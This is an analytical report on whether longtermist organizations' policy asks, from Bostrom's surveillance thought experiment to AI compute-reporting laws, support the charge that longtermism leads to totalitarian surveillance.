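# What longtermist organizations have asked governments to do, and whether it supports the charge of totalitarianism

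## The charge and where it comes from

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Oxford philosophers including Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves developed it into its present form, and it spread through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Longtermists reason that if humanity survives, future people could outnumber everyone alive today many times over, and that extinction would prevent all of them from ever living. They therefore give special weight to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They worry most about engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

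Critics argue that if humanity's survival matters as much as longtermists say, protecting it can justify almost any measure, including mass surveillance (collecting information about a large population without suspecting the individuals in it of wrongdoing). The charge of totalitarianism is the claim that longtermist reasoning justifies mass surveillance and suspended liberties, or leads to them in practice. The charge matters outside philosophy because organizations with longtermist aims or funders now urge governments to adopt laws and treaties.

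### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The dispute centres on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom compares human inventiveness to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Balls can't be put back once they are drawn. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn a black ball yet to luck.

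Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual history he calls "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, so that any science student could have destroyed a city. In his account, a ban on nuclear physics fails because the secret leaks. The state then confiscates glass, but shards lie about everywhere. In the end the authorities rely on paid informants, raids on private homes and execution on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario; in the pessimistic one, order breaks down altogether.

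Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition. States cannot monitor and intercept their own people reliably enough to stop every small group from doing what more than 99 per cent of the population abhors. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

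Cheap bombs are only one way for a world to be vulnerable. A technology might give an advantage to whichever great power struck first. It might give very many people a reason to do small harms that add up to a disaster, as in a far worse version of global warming. Or it might be dangerous in a way nobody had noticed, such as a physics experiment that turned out to destroy the planet.

One of the four responses Bostrom considers is to restrict technological development. He dismisses a general halt as unrealistic and says it would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous lines of research relative to protective ones.

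Another option is to change what people want, and Bostrom's objection to this is partly arithmetical. Nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, or how many willing users it would therefore take to ruin civilization. The number might be one, a thousand or a million, with each order of magnitude about equally likely. Halving the number of willing users lowers it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, that removes roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, which fits the figure Bostrom gives.

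That leaves preventive policing and global governance. By preventive policing, Bostrom means that states watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates what an intensive version might look like with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. Software interprets the encrypted feed in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer over an audio link or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

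Policing inside borders cannot stop a state that wants to strike first, or help when a state declines to police. For those cases he turns to global governance, meaning the capacity to reliably solve the gravest coordination problems between states. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, either strong multilateral institutions or a single dominant superpower could supply it. He concludes that with both policing and global governance in place, humanity could go on inventing safely in most of the scenarios he considers.

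### Whether he recommends it

Nearly every step in Bostrom's argument is conditional. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He holds that worldwide real-time surveillance would be necessary for a *general* capacity to deal with inventions that let anyone cause mass destruction, but he does not claim that such an invention is coming. He concludes that the argument gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He declines to say whether they do.

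He names the dangers himself. Better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion. Ubiquitous surveillance could leave people with unpopular beliefs unable to hide from an intolerant majority, and people who thought they were always being recorded might stop saying anything provocative. A world government would be a single point of failure, since a pernicious ideology that captured it might never be removed. Even a system that a state built and then held in reserve would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", with the risk that somebody would activate it. He explains in a note that he chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of all the ways in which a state could use such a system.

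Still, critics can cite more than a thought experiment. Bostrom argues that the capacity for surveillance may have to exist before a clear danger appears, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a black ball might leave only hours or days to respond. He suggests that even some net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He also writes that if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, a state that refused continuous surveillance because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community". These passages make a case for having the capacity for total surveillance ready, though Bostrom withholds a final verdict.

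The paper closes with much smaller steps that Bostrom would take first: better tracking of key laboratory materials, background checks on some laboratory staff, and tighter know-your-customer rules, which require biotech suppliers to establish who their buyers are. Elsewhere in the paper he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that members of the public need not own the machines. He warns that such measures protect against only some scenarios, and that fundamental changes in policing or global governance may be the only general protection. This complicates the argument for both sides of the dispute, because the small steps look like ordinary regulation, and some of them resemble what longtermist organizations ask for today, but Bostrom presents them as the place to begin.

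At the TED conference in 2019, Bostrom went through the four responses with the host, Chris Anderson, and drew a laugh by suggesting that the name "freedom tag" would make the necklace more appealing. He added that the idea carried huge problems and risks. While the text was still a working paper, at least one sympathetic reader had recommended it in a forum thread, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis: Nick Bostrom's new paper*, but urged Bostrom to reconsider the panopticon passage before publication. The reader thought the passage was an extreme hypothetical that people would probably report as a policy proposal.

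### Torres, Cremer and Kemp

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres, brought the charge to a wide audience in 2021. Torres, a former longtermist, had written a book defending the general idea. In *Against longtermism*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres called the view quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. A companion piece in Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), gives more of the reasoning.

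Torres starts from a calculation by the longtermists Greaves and MacAskill that, if 10^14 people are still to come, cutting near-term extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives (10^14 × 10^-8 = 10^6). If a change too small to measure can be worth a million lives, Torres sees no obvious limit to what it might excuse. Torres also reports that Bostrom has argued for keeping preemptive violence and a global surveillance system among the options. Torres mainly fears what would happen if people with political power took such arguments seriously, but grants that some longtermists have proposed limits on what anyone may do for the sake of the far future.

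Avital Balwit, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, objects that Torres quotes selectively. For example, Torres cites Bostrom's line that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but omits the opening of the sentence, which restricts the point to standard utilitarians, people who judge acts by the total well-being they produce. Without that opening, Bostrom seems to be instructing everyone rather than drawing a consequence from one moral theory. Balwit's correction is fair, but the worry remains because some longtermists are utilitarians of roughly that kind.

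The 2019 paper itself poses a bigger problem for Torres, because its case for surveillance does not depend on astronomical numbers of future people. Bostrom deliberately defined devastation as something well short of extinction that even someone who cares only about people now living would want to avoid. Anyone willing to accept intrusive policing to prevent a billion deaths has to address the argument, longtermist or not. The paper is therefore poor evidence that longtermism in particular leads to total surveillance, though it is better evidence that a founder of the field thought the option worth keeping open.

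Torres has since widened the attack. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru describe longtermism as one of a bundle of ideologies that they hold responsible for the race to build human-level AI. Their main complaint is about eugenics, and they give surveillance much less attention.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) from inside the field. Cremer was at Bostrom's institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, a combination of total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that moving beyond present human biology has value). They add mostly political history to the charge, and this is the more useful part for judging policy.

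Cremer and Kemp argue that governments under threat tend to reach for emergency powers, and that greater fear can justify stronger powers. They call this the "Stomp Reflex". They trace much of the surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 to the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Nuclear weapons, the nearest precedent for an existential threat, left one person with the authority to launch an attack and much of the military hidden from democratic scrutiny. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which countries whose executives had more emergency provisions suffered more deaths, after controlling for the severity of the disaster. They expect governments to be even more tempted to use emergency powers if the threat is human extinction.

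None of this requires bad intentions. Cremer and Kemp say that most believers do not mean to justify abhorrent acts, and they compare them to Marx, who never intended communism to excuse the dictatorships that later invoked it. They read Bostrom less carefully. They describe ubiquitous surveillance and preventive policing as his "preferred solution" and treat the policy box at the head of his paper as a set of recommendations, although Bostrom explicitly offers no judgement on the overall balance. They can, however, point to a popular article from 2021, which tells readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes there might be the only way to stabilize civilization against new technological dangers. The journal version of that sentence is narrower and refers to "a general ability" to stabilize. They also quote a 2002 passage in which Bostrom wrote that a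 nation's decision to develop an extinction-level technology outside treaty control would have to count as an act of aggression, so that others could infringe its sovereignty preemptively.

Behind the dispute over quotation is a real disagreement about whether anyone can stop a dangerous technology. Bostrom thinks a general halt is hopeless, and without it, surveillance is much of what remains. Cremer and Kemp think he gives up too early. They prefer bans and moratoriums, with citizens' assemblies deciding which risks to run, and they cite the 1976 convention against hostile modification of the environment, which seems to have curtailed research into weather weapons. The two positions are closer than they look, since Bostrom also accepts targeted restraint, and enforcing a ban requires finding out who is breaking it. That again raises the question of how much a state may monitor people, though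 probably on a smaller scale. In a later version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp still call the dominant approach undemocratic and aligned with elites who themselves add to the danger.

### The charge from the right

Other critics want more technology, sooner. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, gave the charge a religious form in 2025. In lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, and in an essay on the same theme for the magazine First Things, he warned that a world government could come to power by promising safety from catastrophe. Thiel knew the people he was attacking, having given the keynote at the Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, as the Current Affairs essay records. Much like Cremer and Kemp, he argues that fear of the end of the world opens the way to absolute power. But they would halt some technologies, while Thiel regards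 the urge to halt technology as part of the threat.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, followed in September 2026 with an essay in The Free Press. According to *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Sankar argued that effective altruism is the ideology behind the AI safety movement and that its adherents are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He drew a parallel with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who promised to spend his fortune on protecting humanity and went to prison for stealing billions from his customers. Sankar's accusation is about who will control AI, not about surveillance.

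Pentagon officials have been blunter. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) collects several of their statements. In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the movement of using sanctimonious rhetoric to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology dangerous and "pretty dystopian". Nolan and Forlini connect these remarks to the administration's effort to prevent AI regulation, which gives the officials a reason to discredit people who ask for it. That motive does not make the accusation false, but none of the remarks identifies a proposal that would put citizens under surveillance. They show that powerful people now make a version of the charge, but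 add little other evidence for it.

### Three claims under one name

The charge of totalitarianism contains three claims, so people who argue about it are often addressing different ones. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

Some critics mean that longtermist philosophy entails total control. This is a claim about arguments, and philosophers can test it only by examining the premises: whether future lives count as much as present ones, whether rights limit what anyone may do for a good outcome, and whether surveillance would make the future safer at all. A dictatorship that could never fall would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, so it would be an existential catastrophe by longtermists' own definition. Longtermists therefore have a principled reason to fear the High-tech Panopticon as well as a reason to want it, and the philosophy alone does not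 determine which is stronger.

Others mean that longtermist organizations ask for total control. That claim can be checked against the organizations' policy asks, the measures they publicly urge a government or international body to adopt. A philosopher's journal article counts as a policy ask only if somebody takes it to a legislature. Bostrom's paper is evidence that the idea was in circulation, but not that anybody lobbied for it.

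The remaining claim is that the measures these organizations ask for would lead to total control, whatever the organizations intend. Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, has argued along these lines about model AI bills, and Cremer and Kemp mean the same thing by their comparison with Marx. An organization might sincerely oppose mass surveillance and still draft a law that a later government could use for it, so neither its good faith nor the absence of any demand for surveillance in its publications would rebut the prediction. The relevant evidence is which powers a measure creates, who would hold them, what limits them, and what governments have done with similar powers before.

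Legislators and voters have to decide about a bill even if they leave the philosophical claim unresolved. That decision depends on the claims about requests and consequences, and the texts of the proposals help in assessing both.

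## How to test the charge: whose proposals count and what would prove it

Anyone checking the charge against actual proposals must first decide whose proposals to count, how seriously to take each kind of document, and what would make a measure amount to mass surveillance or suspended liberties. Each decision can bias the result. For example, a defender who counts only official position papers may find nothing alarming, whereas a critic will find something if everything any grantee has ever written counts.

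### The funders and the bodies they pay for

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. For most of its history, it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff investigate causes and recommend grants, and the donors pay. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to its press release about the new name (2025). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a figure of over $1 billion for 2025 alone, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

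Coefficient spends much of this money on causes unrelated to the far future, including malaria prevention, campaigns to build more housing and farm animal welfare. For 2026 it raised its commitment to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for health programmes in poor countries, from $175 million to $1 billion, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The AI share is less certain. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which describes many of its figures as best guesses, estimates it at $400 million in 2025. Technical safety research received $157 million that year, up from $46 million in 2024. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on standards, computing power and international agreements, received $11.5 million over two years, according to the grant text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

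The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller. It organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Twelve evaluators took part in its 2025 round, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommendations. About $9.7 million of that took the form of matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too. These are some of the recipients that work on policy or on measures that later sections examine:

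| Organization | What it works on | Recommended in 2025 | Of which matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Polling and advocacy on AI | $1,635,000 | none |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Halting work towards superintelligent AI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| SecureDNA | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | $1,500,000 | none |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Technology and national security | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
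| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Advocacy on AI | $772,000 | none |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Research on AI policy | $756,000 | $696,000 |
| SecureBio | Defence against engineered pandemics | $754,000 | none |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Research on AI policy | $572,000 | $300,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British policy on extreme risks | $565,000 | $38,000 |
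| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | Food supply after a global catastrophe | $30,000 | none |

The Future of Life Institute both makes grants and campaigns in its own name. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach, according to its *Finances*. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, values his 2021 gift of cryptocurrency at $665.8 million in its profile *Future of Life Institute*. The tax-filing data in Intellispect's *Future of Life Institute* show almost exactly that sum in non-cash contributions. The filing also records a loss of $124 million on asset sales, so the gift probably brought in less cash than that. The institute says that Buterin has no role in its decisions. Tallinn does have a role, as one of its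 five directors, so two of the three main funders overlap.

### How much the money proves

In November 2025 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that worry about catastrophic AI. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and names Open Philanthropy as the largest donor by far. As evidence that the "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI, against 39 per cent of Americans.

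Open Philanthropy replied that it sees technology as a great source of human well-being and that AI has enormous potential but poses unprecedented risks. It described the work it supports as thoughtful and nonpartisan. In the statement Roytburg quotes, it did not dispute the amount of money.

The amount is plausible given what these donors have disclosed, but Sacks's use of it is less convincing. Weiss-Blatt's figure covers efforts to study existential risk from AI as well as efforts to reduce it, so it includes a good deal of laboratory research that few voters will hear about. The gap between Chinese and American opinion could have many causes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. Sacks is right that a few people pay for much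 of this field. But even if they had paid for all the anxious news coverage, it would not follow that they were paying anyone to ask for surveillance.

A grantee's proposal is not necessarily the funder's view. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy recommended grants in AI governance, objected to such inferences in *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view, and he agreed with a critic that people should stop saying it "is funding" a project when it only recommends the project to donors. One donor, Good Ventures, had declined some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, and Muehlhauser's colleagues took such projects to other donors. The critic answered that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, and judging by the 2025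 accounts, the share is now lower, nearer four fifths.

Still, funders shape a field by choosing whom to fund. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving says it expects many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, but that familiarity with its broad perspective will probably improve their chances. A grant is therefore decent evidence that a funder finds an organization's general direction useful, but poor evidence that the funder has approved a particular clause in a bill.

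### A rule for borderline cases

In this report, a longtermist organization is one that states longtermist aims or gets much of its money from funders who do. Applying this definition requires some further decisions.

Reducing existential risk counts as a longtermist aim, even for people who dislike the label or care mainly about those alive today. This broad definition is fairer to the critics. An organization gets "much of its money" from longtermist funders if together they provide at least half of its income. The money has to support work on existential risk, so a grant from Coefficient does not make a malaria charity longtermist.

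When an organization has mixed funding, it makes sense to count only the programmes that longtermist money supports. RAND is a large research corporation with many clients, most of them in government, so its Technology and Security Policy Center counts but RAND as a whole doesn't. The Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, was due $777,000 from Tallinn in 2025. Its papers count only if longtermist grants paid for them.

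Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the hardest case. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors. Muehlhauser sat on its board in 2023 while working at Open Philanthropy, although he held no shares and took no pay. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Some of that may well reach the organizations in the table. But Anthropic sells the product that many of the proposals would regulate. When it supports a rule, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does so out of concern for the future or because its competitors would find the rule harder to meet.

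It is better to leave AI companies out of the count and use their positions for comparison. If Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund back the same bill, the bill counts because of the Action Fund. A request from Anthropic alone is evidence only about Anthropic. Some critics will call this lenient, because the companies and the movement's funders have financial ties to each other. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) shows that Coefficient has a stake in the industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to it as well. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the whole movement has grown too close to the companies. These ties are a reason to doubt that the funders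 will press for the harshest controls on AI, which is nearly the opposite of the totalitarian charge.

The rule also has to apply to both defenders and critics. Defenders cannot exclude MIRI for having written an embarrassing draft treaty, since the institute qualifies by its aim and funding, and critics cannot count an employee's tweet as a MIRI publication.

### What each kind of document is worth

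A thought experiment such as Bostrom's vulnerable world carries the least weight, because it isn't a request to anyone. A personal list of policy ideas is closer to a request, because its author would like the measures adopted, but its weight depends on who the author is, and a graduate student's list tells us little. Tallinn's stated priorities deserve more attention, because he decides where his money goes. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that his priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI.

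Catalogues of policy options are especially easy to misuse because their compilers want breadth and include ideas they would not recommend. One database of policies for reducing AI risk started from 443 ideas that researchers had gathered by early 2023. In a list that long, a reader can find a quotation to support almost any claim.

A model bill is much better evidence of what an organization wants. Its drafters had to decide who would hold a power, what would trigger it and what would happen to people who disobeyed, and no legislator forced the wording on them. The Center for AI Policy's model bills and MIRI's draft treaty are evidence of this kind. Lobbying for a pending bill shows that an organization will commit money and political capital to a measure, but it may support a bill that somebody else wrote despite disliking parts of it.

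Enacted law is the best evidence for the claim about consequences, because officials can actually use the powers it contains. It is weaker evidence than a model bill for the claim about requests, because many people will have changed it. The American controls of October 2022 on exports of advanced chips are an example. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* cites public documents to argue that longtermists were key players in the decision. It concedes that many commentators credit ordinary protectionists and opponents of China, though both accounts could be true.

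According to lukeprog, most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. He gives export controls as one possible example. If he is right, some of what the movement asks for never appears in a public document. Anyone who relies on published proposals should read lobbying disclosures too, and if they find no support for the charge, they should treat that finding as provisional.

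### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) is a good document to practise on because both sides can quote it. It is a personal list by an official at the largest funder, published a month after GPT-4 came out, when many people were asking him what governments should do.

Five of its twelve items would give the government a say over who may hold or run the most powerful systems. The first would control exports of frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, and restrict access to them over the internet "in some ways". A second would have the government track stocks and flows of cutting-edge chips and require a licence to bring large numbers of them together. A third would require developers to get a licence for frontier models. A fourth would add security features to chips for checking compliance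 with the law, monitoring chip activity without leaking trade secrets, limiting use, or shutting the chip down remotely in an emergency. A fifth would create ways to stop large computing clusters and training runs quickly, perhaps with a power cutoff that has no network connection.

The other seven are milder. Four would put duties on developers: stronger security, safety tests with some independent auditing, incident reporting, and clearer liability for harm. The remaining three would fund research on safety, fund research on defensive security, and relax antitrust law a little so that companies could collaborate on both kinds of research.

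None of the twelve proposals calls for watching the general public, but two could involve scrutiny of individuals. The security item includes "personnel" security, which usually means vetting employees. A restriction on internet access to models would be hard to enforce unless providers knew who their customers were and monitored their activity to some extent. Muehlhauser doesn't say how the restriction would work.

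The economist Tyler Cowen, who reproduced the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), was alarmed by the item on security features for chips. He allowed that he might have misunderstood it, but it struck him as a proposal for a complete surveillance society, at least for computers. He seems to have overestimated its scope. The item covers "cutting-edge" chips, and for the related tracking item Muehlhauser suggests the threshold in the October 2022 export controls, which at that time covered data-centre processors but not home computers. Cowen had better reason to worry that the item includes powers to monitor chips and switch them off, with no indication of who would hold those powers, on whose authority, or with what right of appeal.

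Muehlhauser attached many caveats to his post. He wrote that the opinions were his own and not Open Philanthropy's, that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny or was detailed enough to implement immediately, and that any of them might do net harm. He also wrote that the post should not convince anyone, and he added a day later that he thinks the United States generally over-regulates.

Given these caveats, nobody should present the list as Open Philanthropy's programme, and it would be unreasonable to expect a paragraph on remote shutdown to specify an appeals court. But Muehlhauser ended the post by inviting people with skills, networks or funding to help develop the ideas or advocate for them, through a form whose answers would go to him and some of his colleagues. Because he recommends grants, that invitation is more than thinking aloud. He also reported that experts had begun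 to draft details for most of the items.

Muehlhauser says in a footnote that creating the *ability* to slow AI during the most dangerous period, in the future, is more important than slowing it now, and that most of the items on the list would help with that. This resembles Bostrom's argument that a state must build its capacity for surveillance before the danger is plain, though Muehlhauser's target is a small number of very large computers. Any power that a government builds in advance still raises the question of who decides when to use it.

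Selective quotation could make this list look sinister or dull. A critic could accurately quote "monitor chip activity", "limit usage" and "remote shutdown", which all come from one item, and leave out the words "cutting-edge chips". A defender could just as accurately mention only the aviation-style incident reports and research grants.

Funding data can be misused in the same way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a Freedom Track for projects that prevent AI from concentrating authority and perpetuating tyranny, and that track's evaluators recommended $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 award in 2025. A defender could use this to claim that 97 per cent of the award came from people appointed to protect freedom, but the track's label is very little evidence about the treaty that MIRI drafted. Evaluators crossed between tracks so much that year that the fund itself calls the distinctions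 less meaningful, and the Freedom Track's three evaluators recommended almost $14 million against a planned $2 million to $4 million.

The remedy is to report the strongest power in a document alongside any limits the drafters put on it, or "none stated" if they wrote none, and to say what kind of document it is. A missing limit means more in a model bill, where the drafters had the chance to write a safeguard, than in a personal list, where the author may only have been keeping it short.

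### Surveillance and emergency powers in law

Critics and defenders may never agree on whether a measure feels totalitarian, so it helps to use a standard that neither side invented. Human-rights law has one standard for surveillance and another for emergencies.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that the United States and Britain have ratified, prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence (Article 17). The UN committee that monitors the treaty says that interference authorized by law can still be arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the circumstances, so passing a law is not enough to make surveillance acceptable.

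Article 4 permits derogation, a state's formal suspension of some of its human-rights duties, but only when an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must tell the other parties what it has suspended and why. It may suspend the rights to privacy, free expression and freedom of movement, though not a few others, such as freedom from torture and freedom of thought. In a real emergency, then, a government may lawfully restrict most of the liberties that critics of longtermism worry about.

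The important word is "real". In 1984, legal experts meeting in Siracusa, Sicily, wrote principles for interpreting these clauses. The Siracusa Principles do not bind states, though lawyers often rely on them. The principles require a restriction to meet a pressing need, be proportionate and be no harsher than necessary, and the state must justify it. Emergency measures must address an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and a mere "apprehension of potential danger" is not enough.

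That last condition matters a great deal for existential risks because they are very often only potential dangers. A government might satisfy the Principles if it suspended privacy during the release of an engineered virus, but not if it did so because somebody might some day invent an easy way to make one, however many lives it hoped to save. Bostrom's case for building surveillance early conflicts with this rule.

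The fullest guidance on surveillance of whole populations comes from *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The case followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about bulk interception, in which an agency collects large quantities of communications and then searches them. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights did not rule bulk interception unlawful in itself, but it required safeguards throughout. A body independent of the executive must authorize the operation at the outset, the authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent supervisors must be able to review what happened.

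Britain's system failed that standard because a government minister had authorized the interception, the warrant applications did not set out the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. The judges also doubted that collecting data about communications, such as who contacted whom and when, is necessarily less intrusive than reading them.

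A measure can therefore be mass surveillance and still be lawful, and a government can run such a programme without help from longtermists. The judgment does not bind the United States, which many of the proposals address, but it works well as a checklist anywhere.

Totalitarianism involves more than surveillance or emergency rule. In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski identified six features that occur together: an official ideology, a single mass party, rule by terror through the police, and near-total control of mass communication, of weapons and of the economy. Scholars have criticized the list for fitting Hitler's and Stalin's regimes better than later ones. It is still useful as an upper limit, because it shows how far a licensing rule for AI developers is from what "totalitarianism" originally described.

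### Eight questions, and the freedom tag

These sources yield eight questions that a reader can put to any proposal. Bostrom's freedom tag shows what a clear positive looks like.

| Question | The freedom tag |
|---|---|
| How many people does the measure cover? | Everybody |
| What data does it collect, and does that include content? | Continuous sound and video, so content of the most intimate kind |
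| Does it require suspicion of the individual? | No. Recording comes first, and software looks for suspicion in the feed |
| Must a judge or another independent body approve it beforehand? | None mentioned. An officer can question a wearer or send police on the strength of the feed |
| What penalties follow disobedience? | Arrest or other penalties for wearers who ignore repeated warnings |
| How long does it last? | Indefinitely |
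| Can people appeal? | No procedure mentioned |
| Who holds the power? | The state, through monitoring stations and their officers |

Bostrom's proposal includes some protections. Software would blur intimate body parts, the system could withhold faces and names until an investigation needed them, and both people and machines would check the officers for abuse. These protections would matter to anyone who had to live with the tag, but it would still be mass surveillance because of whom it covers, what data it collects and whether it requires suspicion. Even the tag doesn't meet Friedrich and Brzezinski's definition of totalitarianism, because it comes with no party and no official ideology. But a regime that had both would gain from the tag a police apparatus that no twentieth-century dictator had.

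The same three answers decide whether any other proposal amounts to mass surveillance. A proposal suspends liberties if it lets officials detain, search, silence or confine people without independent approval or a prompt appeal, or if it keeps emergency powers in force after the emergency ends. Most of the proposals in question apply to companies. The Covenant is a weak guide to these, because its rights belong to individuals and it contains no right to property. An official who could close a data centre without going to court might not violate Article 17. Asking about approval, appeal and who holds the power would still reveal this lack of oversight, and asking about numbers would show whether the order affects a few firms or millions of customers.

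One model bill or draft treaty that meets either description, from an organization that qualifies under the rule, would prove that *some* longtermist organization has asked for what the critics fear. To prove the charge against the whole movement, critics would need several such texts from well-funded organizations, or a major funder that kept paying for the work after reading them. Defenders have to show that the strongest powers proposed in the most important documents meet neither description, and citing more harmless proposals doesn't help them do that.

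## Reporting of computing power and tracking of chips

Many of the longtermist organizations' policy requests on AI concern compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says regulators like compute because outsiders can detect a large training run from its heavy use of electricity and equipment, governments can deny people access to the chips, and anyone with the right records can count the computer's arithmetic operations, called FLOPs. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

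Some of the resulting measures require AI companies to report on their own models. Those that require sellers of chips or computing time to collect information about their customers come closer to what critics of longtermism fear.

### What AI companies have to report

Four measures rely on a compute threshold for training.

| Measure | Trigger | What companies report, and to whom | Status in December 2026 |
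|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training plans, security and safety-test results, to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP; the heaviest duties need $500 million in annual revenue as well | Serious safety incidents and summaries of catastrophic risk, to the state's emergency office; safety plans, to the public | In force since January 2026 |
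| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as SB 53 after amendment | Safety incidents within 72 hours, to an office in the state's financial regulator | Takes effect January 2027 |
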